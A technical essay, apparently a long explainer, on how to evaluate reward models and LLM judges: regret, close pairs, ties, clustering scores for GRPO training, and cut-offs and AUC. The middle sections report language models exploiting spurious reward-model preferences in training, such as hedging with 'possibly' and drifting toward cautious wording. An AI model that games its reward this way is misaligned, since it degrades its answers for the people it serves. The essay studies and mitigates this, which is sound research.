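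Suppose a reward model scores pairs of coding answers whose gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It gives exact scores to 89% of the pairs. In the other 11%, which have the largest gaps, one answer works and the other crashes but comes with a confident explanation. The reward model scores both answers midway between their true values, with the crashing one a hair ahead. Its average error is 0.05 and its accuracy is 89%. A scorer whose errors never exceed 0.05 could have almost the same accuracy, 90%, but its regret could be at most 0.005. This one has a regret of 0.10, or twenty times as much. (Rare large errors do more damage still when software selects from many responses.)

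The score margin can also be narrow when the gap in quality is large. Suppose one translation of a leaflet reads "Do not take this medicine with alcohol" and another leaves out "not". A scorer that counts matching words may give them nearly equal scores, though the second could hurt someone. If the gap is 0.8 and the margin is 0.01, the scorer's errors on the two translations add up to at least 0.79, so the proof doesn't apply. But software that has only the scores can't distinguish this case from one where the translations are almost equally good.

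Two options can be close in measured quality but have very different consequences. Suppose we measure a program's quality by the share of 100 checks it passes. If one version passes all 100 and another passes 99, their scores differ by only 0.01. But if the failed check tests whether users can log in, the second version is useless. Low regret in measured quality implies low real losses only if small differences in the measure always correspond to small differences in what people care about.

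Small losses can also add up, especially if the errors are biased in one direction. Suppose a team considers thirty changes to a chatbot, one after another. Fifteen would each raise its quality by 0.01, and the other fifteen would each lower it by 0.01 and make answers longer. With a perfect scorer, the team would accept only the good changes and raise quality by 0.15. Deciding by coin toss would leave quality unchanged on average. With a scorer that slightly favours long answers, the team could accept all the harmful changes and reject all the good ones, lowering quality by 0.15. The total regret would then be 0.30, at 0.01 per decision.

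Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, give an example from reinforcement learning. An agent can eat cake or abstain, over and over. Eating brings an immediate reward of 1 but also a 50% chance of moving permanently to a bad state. The researchers set the cost of the bad state so that eating once, then abstaining forever, is worse than always abstaining by only a small amount ε. If the agent's estimates are off by ε, it may eat every time. It loses ε on the first occasion, and half the time it is still there to make the same mistake again. If it discounts each later step by a factor γ, its total loss is

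ε + (γ/2)ε + (γ/2)²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ/2).

That is almost 2ε when γ is close to 1. The total stays low because eating cake soon ends the sequence of choices. If the agent could make the same mistake forever, the total would be ε / (1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99.

Their experiment with a simulated bicycle involves far more decisions. The agent has to keep its balance and ride to a goal one kilometre away, choosing an action every hundredth of a second. A successful ride typically takes at least 50,000 steps, and each one contributes very little to reaching the goal. With the standard method for computing action values on a coarse grid, the agent at first circled the goal forever. Bellemare and colleagues changed the method to lower the values of inferior actions, which widened the gaps between those actions and the best one without changing which action was best. The agent then learned to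 reach the goal much sooner.

### Choosing between two systems

A choice between two systems affects the answer to every later prompt. If a developer picks a version whose error rate is one percentage point higher, it will give 10,000 more wrong answers per million questions. Such choices are often close, since a new version may be only slightly better or worse than the last.

Researchers who develop metrics for generated text have studied choices between close options for years and found that the usual tests were too easy. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that outlier systems often led researchers to trust a translation metric too much.

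Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked at the differences that researchers actually care about. They studied ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. In the papers they surveyed, new systems typically improved on earlier ones by 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words. They then calculated Kendall's tau between ROUGE and human judgements of whole systems, using two datasets:

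| Dataset | All pairs of systems | Pairs within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (16 systems) | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm (25 systems) | 0.73 | 0.00 |

A tau of 0.08 means ranking about 54% of pairs correctly. Most of ROUGE's apparent agreement with people came from pairs of systems that were several points apart. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the meaning of words, had the same problem to a lesser degree. Its tau on SummEval was 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest scores.

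These figures are uncertain. Sixteen systems make only 120 pairs, and about 24 of them were within 0.5 points. People had judged only 100 summaries from each system, and the researchers caution that this may be too few to tell similar systems apart. They also selected pairs by score margin, not by the true gap in quality. A tau near 0 shows that a lead of less than 0.5 points is almost no help in predicting which system people prefer, but it doesn't measure how much worse the wrong choice would be.

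*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), a much larger study, grouped pairs of translation systems by how clearly human ratings separated them. It used 2.3 million ratings of translated sentences, which Microsoft had collected while developing its translation systems. It compared BLEU, the old word-matching metric, with COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings. The table below gives the share of system pairs that each metric put in the same order as the average human rating. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference in ratings at least as large as the one observed if the systems were equally good. The figures for pairs above 0.05 are calculated by subtraction from the other rows, which the paper reports.

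| p-value of the human comparison | Pairs | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| 0.001 to 0.05 | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| Above 0.05 | 1,627 | about 70% | about 60% |
| All pairs | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |

COMET disagreed with people on about 555 pairs, but roughly 495 of these were pairs that people couldn't reliably separate either. This is good evidence that most mistakes happen where they matter least. BLEU disagreed with people on about 850 pairs, roughly one and a half times as many as COMET. But on the pairs where people saw a significant difference, BLEU made about 200 errors and COMET about 60, a ratio of more than three to one. Kocmi and colleagues argue that relying on BLEU alone led to bad deployment decisions.

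However, the p-value depends on how many sentences people rated as well as on the size of the gap, so some of the pairs above 0.05 may differ by enough to matter. Average regret would show whether they do, but the researchers deliberately scored only the direction of each choice.

Developers choosing between systems usually have the metric's scores but no human ratings, so Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, estimated how often a metric agrees with people when one system leads by a given margin. They sorted 6,530 pairs of translation systems by score margin, calculated accuracy on groups of 300 pairs with similar margins, and fitted a smooth curve. The table shows how large a lead, in each metric's own points, corresponds to a given rate of agreement with people.

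| Metric | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi (needs no reference translation) | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

How reliable a lead is depends on how the two systems are related. A lead of 2 BLEU points agreed with people about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time, little better than chance, when different teams had built them. Unrelated systems produce more varied translations, and BLEU, which matches words, may respond to their style as much as their quality. CometKiwi's accuracy depended much less on whether the systems were related. On public data from the 2022 and 2023 WMT competitions, COMET was more accurate than the thresholds predicted, while an older metric that needs no reference was considerably less accurate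 than predicted.

Testing on more sentences won't fix this. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* shows that, as a test set grows, one system's lead over another stays about the same while the p-value falls. A low p-value is evidence that the metric would still score the same system higher on other sentences of the same kind, but not that people would prefer that system.

These studies tested translation and summarisation metrics, most of which compare text with a human-written reference. Reward models don't use a reference, and may be better or worse at close choices, but the same method should work for them. A developer can group past comparisons by the size of the reward model's margin and check how often people agreed with the model in each group, provided that the systems in those comparisons are related to each other in the same way as those in the new choice.

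### Why human labels fail on close pairs

A reward model may score poorly on close pairs because the labels are noisy. Suppose 52% of people prefer one response to the other in each pair, and the tester asks one person per pair. Even a model that always picks the response most people prefer would match only about 52% of the labels. Asking more people about each pair helps, but the number needed rises steeply as the split approaches 50/50.

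Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for this number. Let people prefer one option with probability 0.5 + δ. In a sample of n votes, its share of the vote has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects an even split if the share differs from 50% by more than 1.96 standard deviations. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the expected lead must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger. Therefore

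δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n, which gives n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²).

For a 52% preference, δ is 0.02 and n is about 4,900 votes. A 55% preference takes about 785 votes and a 60% preference takes about 196, because halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed. Lee mostly uses a stricter standard, which requires the test to succeed 90% of the time. Under that standard, distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 6,600 votes.

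Few comparisons get that many. Lee looked at 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. In six pairs, each chatbot was preferred between 40% and 60% of the time, and a typical pair among these needed about 500 votes to meet the 90% standard. Six pairs are too few to estimate how common close comparisons are, but larger datasets also contain many. On BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code that two models have written, 27 of 66 pairs were in the same range. In a dataset of about 5,000 comparisons of generated images, 14% were. A test that finds no difference in such cases often had too few votes, and it doesn't show that the options are equally good.

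These calculations leave out ties, which are more common when the options are close. For the typical well-sampled pair on Chatbot Arena, 11.4% of votes were ties. Among pairs with preferences between 40% and 60%, the figure was 21.1%. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, the estimated lead shrinks and the required number of votes grows.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the lead before deciding how many more to collect. In his example, one option gets 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that about 730 votes are needed. But with 50 votes, the standard deviation of that share is 7 percentage points. The true preference could easily be 50%, where no number of votes would reveal a difference, or 62%, where about 180 would be enough. A pilot this small can identify a very clear preference, but it can't reliably show how many votes are needed when the options are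 close.

Two systems can split the vote almost evenly even when their responses differ greatly in quality. One chatbot might be far better at code and the other far better at poetry, so that each wins about half the votes. If those advantages are equally large, picking the wrong chatbot for all users would cause little regret. Software that picked the better response to each prompt could still gain a lot, but not if it relied on a scorer that couldn't tell the responses apart.

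### Tests that leave out close pairs

Testers often leave out close pairs because they are hard to label and each mistake on them does little harm. This can greatly raise the reported accuracy. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, leaving out the pairs that people couldn't reliably separate raised COMET's accuracy from 83.4% to 96.5%. Both figures are useful, but the higher one is for an easier task than choosing between two similar systems. WMT's soft pairwise accuracy includes the close pairs.

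In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped a small language model partway through its solutions to 500 math problems and listed the tokens it was reasonably likely to write next. They let the model finish the solution 128 times from each candidate token, and measured the candidate's quality as the share of those solutions with the right answer. They then tested whether a probe, a simple linear formula applied to the model's internal activations, could identify the better candidate in a pair. The experiment excluded most of the pairs.

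Of the 5,515 pairs of candidates with different measured quality, the main test kept only the 729 (13%) with a gap of at least 0.08, which came from 199 of the 500 problems. The limit is this large because of sampling error. With 128 attempts, the standard deviation can be as high as 0.044 for each measured quality and 0.062 for the difference between two of them. A measured gap of 0.08 is then about 1.3 standard deviations, enough for roughly 90% confidence that the order is right. Yang and colleagues estimated at least that much confidence for all 729 pairs, but for only 26% of the full set.

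The limit made the labels more trustworthy, but the test covered few of the choices the model faces. On average, the best and worst candidates for a problem differed by only 0.073, which is below the limit. On the remaining pairs, the best probe scored 58.7% on a measure similar to pairwise accuracy, where guessing gets 50%.

Yang and colleagues also reported regret over all 500 problems, including those with only close candidates. Regret was 0.0323 for the probe's top choice and 0.0355 for a random choice, so the probe recovered about 9% of the regret from random choice. The true recovery is probably somewhat higher, because with only 128 attempts per candidate, the highest measured quality tends to be an overestimate, which inflates both regrets by the same amount.

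A gain of 0.003 per choice could add up, because a model makes thousands of choices in a long solution. Yang and colleagues tested this by fitting a similar probe on 400 of the 500 problems and letting it choose up to 64 tokens in each new solution to the other 100. The model got 54.5% of answers right with the probe and 50.2% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from 0.6 to 8.3 percentage points. Choosing at random among the same candidates gave 51.8%, so some of the improvement may have come from intervening at all rather than from the probe's choices.

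## Responses of equal quality

When two responses are equally good, the regret is zero whichever one the software picks, so a scorer that rates one higher does no harm in that choice. But in training, the same difference in scores can do a lot of harm, because the language model can learn to produce responses like the one that scored higher.

Reward models nearly always give different scores to responses of equal quality, because a score has many decimal places and depends on the exact wording. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models*. Bradley–Terry training only partly corrects it. If labellers choose between two kinds of answer at random, the loss is lowest when both kinds get the same score. But if 55% of labellers pick the longer of two equally good answers, the loss is lowest when the longer one scores higher by log(0.55/0.45),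 or about 0.2.

### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues split accuracy into two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that the scorer puts the better response ahead when one response is better:

D = P(r(x,a) > r(x,b) given q(x,a) > q(x,b)).

Specificity is the probability that the scorer ties two responses when they are equally good:

S = P(r(x,a) = r(x,b) given q(x,a) = q(x,b)).

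Oversensitivity is 1 − S. Testers rarely care about a difference in the sixth decimal place, so they can choose a tie margin ε and treat scores that differ by at most ε as tied. D then requires a lead of more than ε, and S requires a difference of at most ε.

Under Razin and colleagues' sign-based definition of accuracy, a pair of equally good responses counts as correct only if the scores tie exactly. Sorting the pairs into equal and unequal ones gives

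accuracy = P(equal) × S + P(unequal) × D, with ε = 0.

If 30% of pairs are equal in quality, a reward model with a D of 98% that never predicts a tie has an accuracy of 0.7 × 98%, or about 69%. On a benchmark with no equal pairs, its accuracy is 98%. Most benchmarks are of this kind because they assume that one response to each prompt is better than the others.

### Perfect ordering without ties

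A reward model can order every unequal pair correctly and still be as oversensitive as possible. The proof assumes that quality is a whole number, such as 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, and that the score is

r = s × q + d + error,

where s and d are constants for the prompt and the error is always smaller than s/2 in size. If two responses differ in quality, s × q differs by at least s. Their errors differ by less than s, so they can't reverse the order, and D is 100%. If two responses are equally good, their scores differ only by their errors. Errors that can take any value in a range almost never match exactly, so S is 0%.

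A tie margin helps, but it also hides some real differences. Suppose the errors are independent and spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, and measure ε in units of s. The errors of two equally good responses then differ by more than ε with probability (1 − ε)². A response that is better by one level fails to lead by more than ε with probability ε²/2. Therefore

S = 1 − (1 − ε)² and D = 1 − ε²/2.

| Tie margin | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
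|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81% |
| 0.67 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The average never exceeds five-sixths, or 83%. Replacing the scores with two levels, divided halfway between the typical scores of wrong and right answers, makes both measures 100%. But this requires knowing the halfway point, which can differ for every prompt.

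It also requires errors that never push a score across the halfway point. With normally distributed errors, two levels improve specificity but put the right answer ahead less often. If right and wrong answers are two standard deviations apart, the raw scores put the right answer ahead in 92% of pairs. The two-level scores do so in 71%, tie the answers in 27% and reverse them in 2.5%. If software breaks the ties at random, it picks the right answer 84% of the time, still below the 92% with raw scores. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of D and S is still higher with two levels, but software that has to pick one response gains nothing from a higher S.

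### Eight answers to one question

The paper illustrates oversensitivity with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The table lists the scores that ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, gave to six right answers and two wrong ones.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | yes | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | 0.042 |
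| Jack Sock | no | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | yes | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | 0.031 |
| Martina Hingis | no | 0.031 |

Twelve pairs contain a right answer and a wrong one. With a tie margin of 0.008, ArmoRM puts the right answer ahead in seven of them, so its discriminative ability is 58%. Sixteen pairs contain two equally good answers (fifteen with two right answers and one with two wrong ones), and ArmoRM ties three of them, for a specificity of 19%.

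Another reward model, Skywork V1, discriminates better, with ten of the twelve pairs correct at a tie margin of 3. But it scores two correct answers, Djokovic and Farah, at −1.3 and −19.3, and a wrong answer, Sock, at −18.8, slightly above Farah. The two singles champions are also ArmoRM's top two, so the scores may partly reflect the players' fame.

### How training enlarges small differences

The training algorithm GRPO calculates each response's advantage as

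advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four equally good responses score 0.498, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.502. The average is 0.500 and the standard deviation is 0.0014, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 are spread a hundred times wider but give the same advantages. If all four scores were identical, every advantage would be zero.

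Random errors would largely cancel over many prompts, but a consistent preference accumulates. If the reward model slightly favours cautious wording among equally correct answers, each update makes cautious wording more likely. Soon most responses are cautious and the most cautious score highest, so training continues in that direction even after the wording has started to make answers worse.

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with scores in a related setting, where GRPO was used to train a judge. One version of the judge earned more reward the further apart it scored a preferred and a rejected response. Its scores moved towards the extremes and training collapsed. Song and colleagues attribute this to both the incentive and the division within each group. However, four other versions used the same division without the incentive and didn't collapse, so the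 division alone was not enough to cause the problem.

### Grouping scores into clusters

Viswanathan and colleagues try to remove spurious differences in score by giving responses with similar scores the same reward. This requires an estimate of how uncertain each score is, so they run the reward model four times on each response, each time randomly switching off 2% of the values passing through the network (Monte Carlo dropout), and calculate the standard deviation of the four scores.

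They then treat each score as normally distributed and estimate the probability that two responses' scores lie within a distance Δ of each other. For scores μ₁ and μ₂ with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, this is

Φ((Δ − (μ₁ − μ₂)) / σ) − Φ((−Δ − (μ₁ − μ₂)) / σ), where σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The algorithm merges responses into clusters, but only if this probability exceeds a set level for every pair in the cluster. The lowest cluster gets the lowest whole number as its reward, the next cluster gets the next number, and so on.

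The first test used the Ties subset of RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues wrote its 102 prompts by hand, with some help from AI models. One prompt, which asks for a colour of the rainbow, has seven right answers and many wrong ones. The subset's own score has two parts. A reward model gets the first part if it scores every right answer above every wrong one. It gets the second if the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread among the right answers.

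A reward model can earn both parts and still be quite oversensitive. If the right answers score 10, 8 and 6 and the wrong ones score 1 or less, the lead is at least 5, which exceeds the spread of 4. But if a language model in training writes only right answers to that prompt, GRPO still rewards the one that scores 10 and penalizes the one that scores 6. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore calculated D and S on the same prompts, with the tie margin for each prompt set at 10% of the spread of its scores. The table shows each figure before and after clustering.

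| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Subset's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

For all four models, clustering raised the average of D and S but lowered the subset's own score. The score fell partly because a single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails the whole prompt. Even so, the share of prompts on which Skywork V1 scored every right answer above every wrong one fell from 99.0% to 74.5%. Specificity is also calculated as if all wrong answers were equally bad, although "pink" is arguably a better answer to the rainbow question than "Tuesday".

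In the Wimbledon example, a wrong answer can be tied with a right one. The researchers chose Δ using 13 handwritten prompts, and set it to 10 for Skywork V1. If dropout changes the scores only slightly, Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh form one cluster, and Cabal and Farah are in the other with both wrong answers. For ArmoRM, Δ is 0.08, which is larger than the range of scores in the table, so all eight answers may well get the same reward.

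### Training on clustered scores

Viswanathan and colleagues planted a spurious preference to see if clustering prevents a language model from exploiting it. They trained reward models on pairs of responses to prompts with precise instructions. In 80% or 90% of the pairs, the preferred response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, both responses were equally correct and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly".

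Language models trained on the raw scores first improved at following instructions and then got worse. In the 80% version, they also hedged heavily. One model answered a riddle by first guessing a casino or possibly a nightclub, and eventually wrote "possibly" in sentence after sentence. Models trained on clustered scores hedged less and kept most of their ability to follow instructions. A simpler remedy, limiting the most extreme fifth of the scores, worked well in the 90% version but failed badly in the 80% version.

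The second experiment used the four public reward models. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on about 60,000 prompts and tested it on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems. They used two strengths of KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, and ran each combination three times. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers counted the other 14 as showing no significant difference.

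The results on MATH, the harder set of mathematics problems, suggest some caution. The model solved 47.2% of the problems before training.

| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw → clustered | Strong penalty, raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 51.9 → 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9 | 48.5 → 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |

The three largest gains only brought the model back towards its starting score, so clustering mostly limited the damage from poor rewards. The fall from 51.6 to 33.4 counts as "no significant difference" because it came from one of the three runs, in which the model started answering the examples in its prompt instead of the question. With only three runs, it's hard to tell how often that would happen. All the experiments used one base model and one training algorithm. Clustering also slowed training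 by about 15%.

Putting equally good responses in the same cluster removes any false difference between their scores. But GRPO also normalises the clustered rewards, so wrongly splitting the responses can enlarge that difference. For example, if the algorithm splits four equally good responses into a cluster of three and a cluster of one, the rewards might be 1, 1, 1 and 2. The advantages are then −0.58 for each of the three and 1.73 for the other, however close the original scores were.

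### Does quality come in classes?

The theory depends on responses falling into a limited number of classes, with everything in a class equally good. Viswanathan and colleagues defend this on the grounds that people can perceive only so many differences. That seems reasonable for questions with right and wrong answers, but more doubtful for essays. If an essay goes through a hundred drafts, each improving on the last by one small edit, readers may be unable to tell any draft from the next, yet all of them would prefer the hundredth to the first. Any division into classes then has to separate two neighbouring drafts that nobody can tell apart.

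People also disagree about which responses are equal. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank research reports written by AI systems, and allowed ties. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, with a tie from only one of them counted as a disagreement. The paper reports that agreement rises to 82.9% if those cases count as half an agreement. That figure can't be quite right, because counting every disagreement that way would give only 77.5%, but many of the disagreements seem to have been about whether two reports were equal.

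Fine distinctions can also be useful. Suppose a language model makes eight attempts at a hard programming task with ten checks. One attempt passes eight checks and the others pass two. If the reward is 1 for passing every check and 0 otherwise, all eight attempts tie and the model learns nothing from them. A score that reflects partial progress would favour the best attempt. Style can matter too, particularly when every response is correct. For example, a hedged answer to a medical question may be better than a confident one. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that grouping scores could slow learning and lower the best performance a model reaches.

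Slight preferences in training data may be mostly noise. Song and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators chose the better of two responses and graded how much better it was. When Song and colleagues dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences, their judge's average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 70.7% to 72.9%, although it had fewer training examples.

### Judges that tie too often

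A judge that gives whole-number or rounded scores often has the opposite fault. It ties responses that differ in quality, as Landesberg's main judge did on most pairs. If software breaks a tie at random, it picks the worse response half the time, so the average regret is half the gap in quality. That is 0.2 for a tie between responses worth 0.9 and 0.5, and 0.005 for a tie between responses worth 0.70 and 0.69.

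Scoring each response several times and averaging the results removes most ties. Song and colleagues tested this on their largest judge, which writes a critique and then a score from 0 to 10. They gave each tied pair half credit, since breaking ties at random would be right half the time on average.

| Scores per response | Pairs tied | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 79.6% |
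| 8 | 0.47% | 81.4% |

Fewer ties explain only about half of the improvement. With one score per response, the judge was right on roughly 79.5% of the pairs it didn't tie. If it had done equally well on the tied pairs, its overall accuracy would have risen by a little over two points instead of the actual 4.2. The rest probably comes from averaging out errors that had put some pairs in the wrong order. Repeated scoring also helped when Song and colleagues used the judge to train a small language model. The small model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0% with one score per response and to 56.6% with four.

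In these benchmarks, one response in every pair is labelled better, so breaking a tie never lowers expected accuracy. When two responses are equally good, however, repeated scoring makes a judge more oversensitive. Suppose a judge gives each response a 7 or an 8 with equal probability. Single scores tie half the time, but averages of eight scores tie only 20% of the time.

A tie margin of 0.5 restores nearly all the ties, because the averages differ by that much or less 98% of the time. A real difference can still exceed the margin. If a better response gets an 8 or a 9 with equal probability, a single score puts it ahead of the weaker one 75% of the time, while an average of eight scores puts it ahead by more than half a point 96% of the time.

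### Setting a tie margin

The best tie margin depends on how many of the pairs are equal. In the model with evenly spread errors, if a share w of the pairs are equal and the others differ by one level, the share of pairs that the scorer either orders correctly or correctly ties is

w × (1 − (1 − ε)²) + (1 − w) × (1 − ε²/2).

This is highest when the margin ε is 2w / (1 + w), where w is the share of pairs that are equal. The best margin is 0.67 if half the pairs are equal and 0.18 if a tenth are. A developer who tunes the margin on a test set with many ties will therefore set it too wide for ordinary use.

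With real data, a tester needs labels that allow ties. The tester can try a range of margins, keep the one that correctly orders or ties the most pairs, and then test it on other prompts. The labels can also show whether a margin is needed. Hwang and colleagues set tie thresholds for their judge's continuous scores because their experts could declare ties, which the judge could never have matched otherwise.

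A margin works for comparing two responses but doesn't sort a larger set into groups. With a margin of 0.5, a score of 5.4 ties with both 5.0 and 5.8, but 5.0 and 5.8 don't tie with each other. Clustering avoids this contradiction by putting 5.4 in a different group from either 5.0 or 5.8.

Software that must pick one response can use the raw scores instead of breaking ties at random. In the example with normally distributed errors, choosing by raw score gave the right answer 92% of the time, against 84% for two levels with random tie-breaking. A tie can be useful when the options differ in cost, because a developer who knows that two systems are equally good can choose the cheaper one.

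## Pass-or-fail cut-offs

A scorer can rank outputs perfectly and still lead to wrong pass-or-fail decisions. Suppose software shows an answer only if it scores at least 0.5. Three good answers score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and three bad ones score 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. Every good answer scores higher than every bad one, but the software rejects all six. A cut-off of 0.3 would separate the good answers from the bad, but a developer can't work that out from the ranking alone.

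### A separate constant for every prompt

Preference data don't determine the cut-off either, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, proves that the same is true for rankings of more than two responses.

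Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores can change which responses pass a cut-off. Suppose a reward model scores two prompts, giving the good response to each 1.5 and the bad one 0.5. A cut-off of 1 classifies all four responses correctly. A second model gives the same scores for the first prompt but adds 1 to both scores for the second, so both of that prompt's responses pass. A third subtracts 1 instead, so both fail. The three models have the same training loss and pairwise accuracy, and they make the same best-of-n choices.

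In practice the constants carry some information, because one network computes all the scores and may learn which prompts tend to get good responses. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how useful the differences between prompts' constants are. They pooled the responses to many prompts and kept the highest-scoring 30%, which amounts to using one cut-off for every prompt. Their main data were 378 prompts from HelpSteer with four responses each, which people had rated from 0 to 4. The responses kept using each of six public reward models had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the ratings themselves.

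The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. It fell most for a model trained on pairwise preferences. So the raw scores contained useful information about which prompts had better responses, even though the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't require it.

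Keeping a better mix of prompts, without reordering any prompt's responses, could have raised the average rating by another 0.36 to 0.48 points. Also correcting the order of responses within each prompt would have added only 0.04 to 0.06 more.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models on the ratings. One version learned to match both the average rating for each prompt and the differences in rating between its responses. Another learned only the differences. At the larger of two sizes, the second version had slightly higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it kept were rated 0.12 points lower. A developer who chose between the two by pairwise accuracy would pick the worse filter.

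### AUC and the default cut-off

Developers often report the AUC of a pass-or-fail scorer, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how the share of good outputs accepted rises with the share of bad outputs accepted as the cut-off falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives the formula with half credit for ties:

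AUC = (number of good–bad pairs with the good output ahead + ½ × number of tied pairs) / (number of good–bad pairs).

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The six answers at the start of this section have an AUC of 1. The formula contains no cut-off. If a developer halves every score, the AUC stays the same, but a cut-off of 0.5 now accepts only outputs that used to score at least 1.

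Zhong, Li and Lai found a real case almost as extreme in *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026). They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a decision instead of text. Given a sum such as 674 + 27 − 60 and three candidate answers, Jev had to label each candidate true or false. Each of the 100 sums had two sets of candidates, one with the right answer and one without it.

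The AUC was 0.985, so right answers nearly always scored higher than wrong ones. But wrong answers often scored above 0.5, the default cut-off. At that cut-off, Jev labelled all three candidates correctly in only 88 of the 200 sets and accepted more than one answer in 55. The researchers then chose a new cut-off for each kind of task, using 20 other problems.

| Task | New cut-off | Sets fully correct at 0.5 | Sets fully correct at new cut-off |
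|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.74 | 88 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
| Purchase totals | 0.80 | 62 of 200 | 155 of 200 |
| Time calculations | 0.66 | 110 of 160 | 124 of 160 |
| Counting | 0.79 | 154 of 160 | 155 of 160 |

The cut-off also depended on the question format. Jev's interface has a Boolean question type as well as a choice between options called true and false. With the Boolean type and a cut-off of 0.5, Jev got 196 of 200 arithmetic sets right.

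In another version, Jev picked one of the three answers or "None". It found the right answer 99% of the time when there was one, but chose "None" for only 7% of the sets without a right answer. When Zhong and colleagues rejected every set in which "None" scored at least 0.03, correct rejections rose to 79% and correct picks fell only to 97%. Even a 3% probability for "None" was therefore a strong sign that no answer was right. The problems were synthetic and had exact answers, so a suitable cut-off may be harder to find for less clear-cut tasks.

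Judges that report only a verdict have a similar problem. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared the probability that a judge gives to the word "YES" with the verdict itself. A verdict has two levels, so many pairs tie. If the judge accepts a share T of good outputs and a share F of bad ones, then

AUC = T(1 − F) + ½[TF + (1 − T)(1 − F)] = ½[T + (1 − F)],

which is the average of the shares it gets right among good and bad outputs (balanced accuracy). For a Qwen2.5 judge on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUC was 0.873 for the probability and 0.582 for the verdict.

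Reducing scores to pass or fail loses some of their ordering, but that explains only part of the drop. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.873 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 0.79 at the best cut-off. The rest of the drop probably comes from a badly placed cut-off.

### Setting the cut-off from costs

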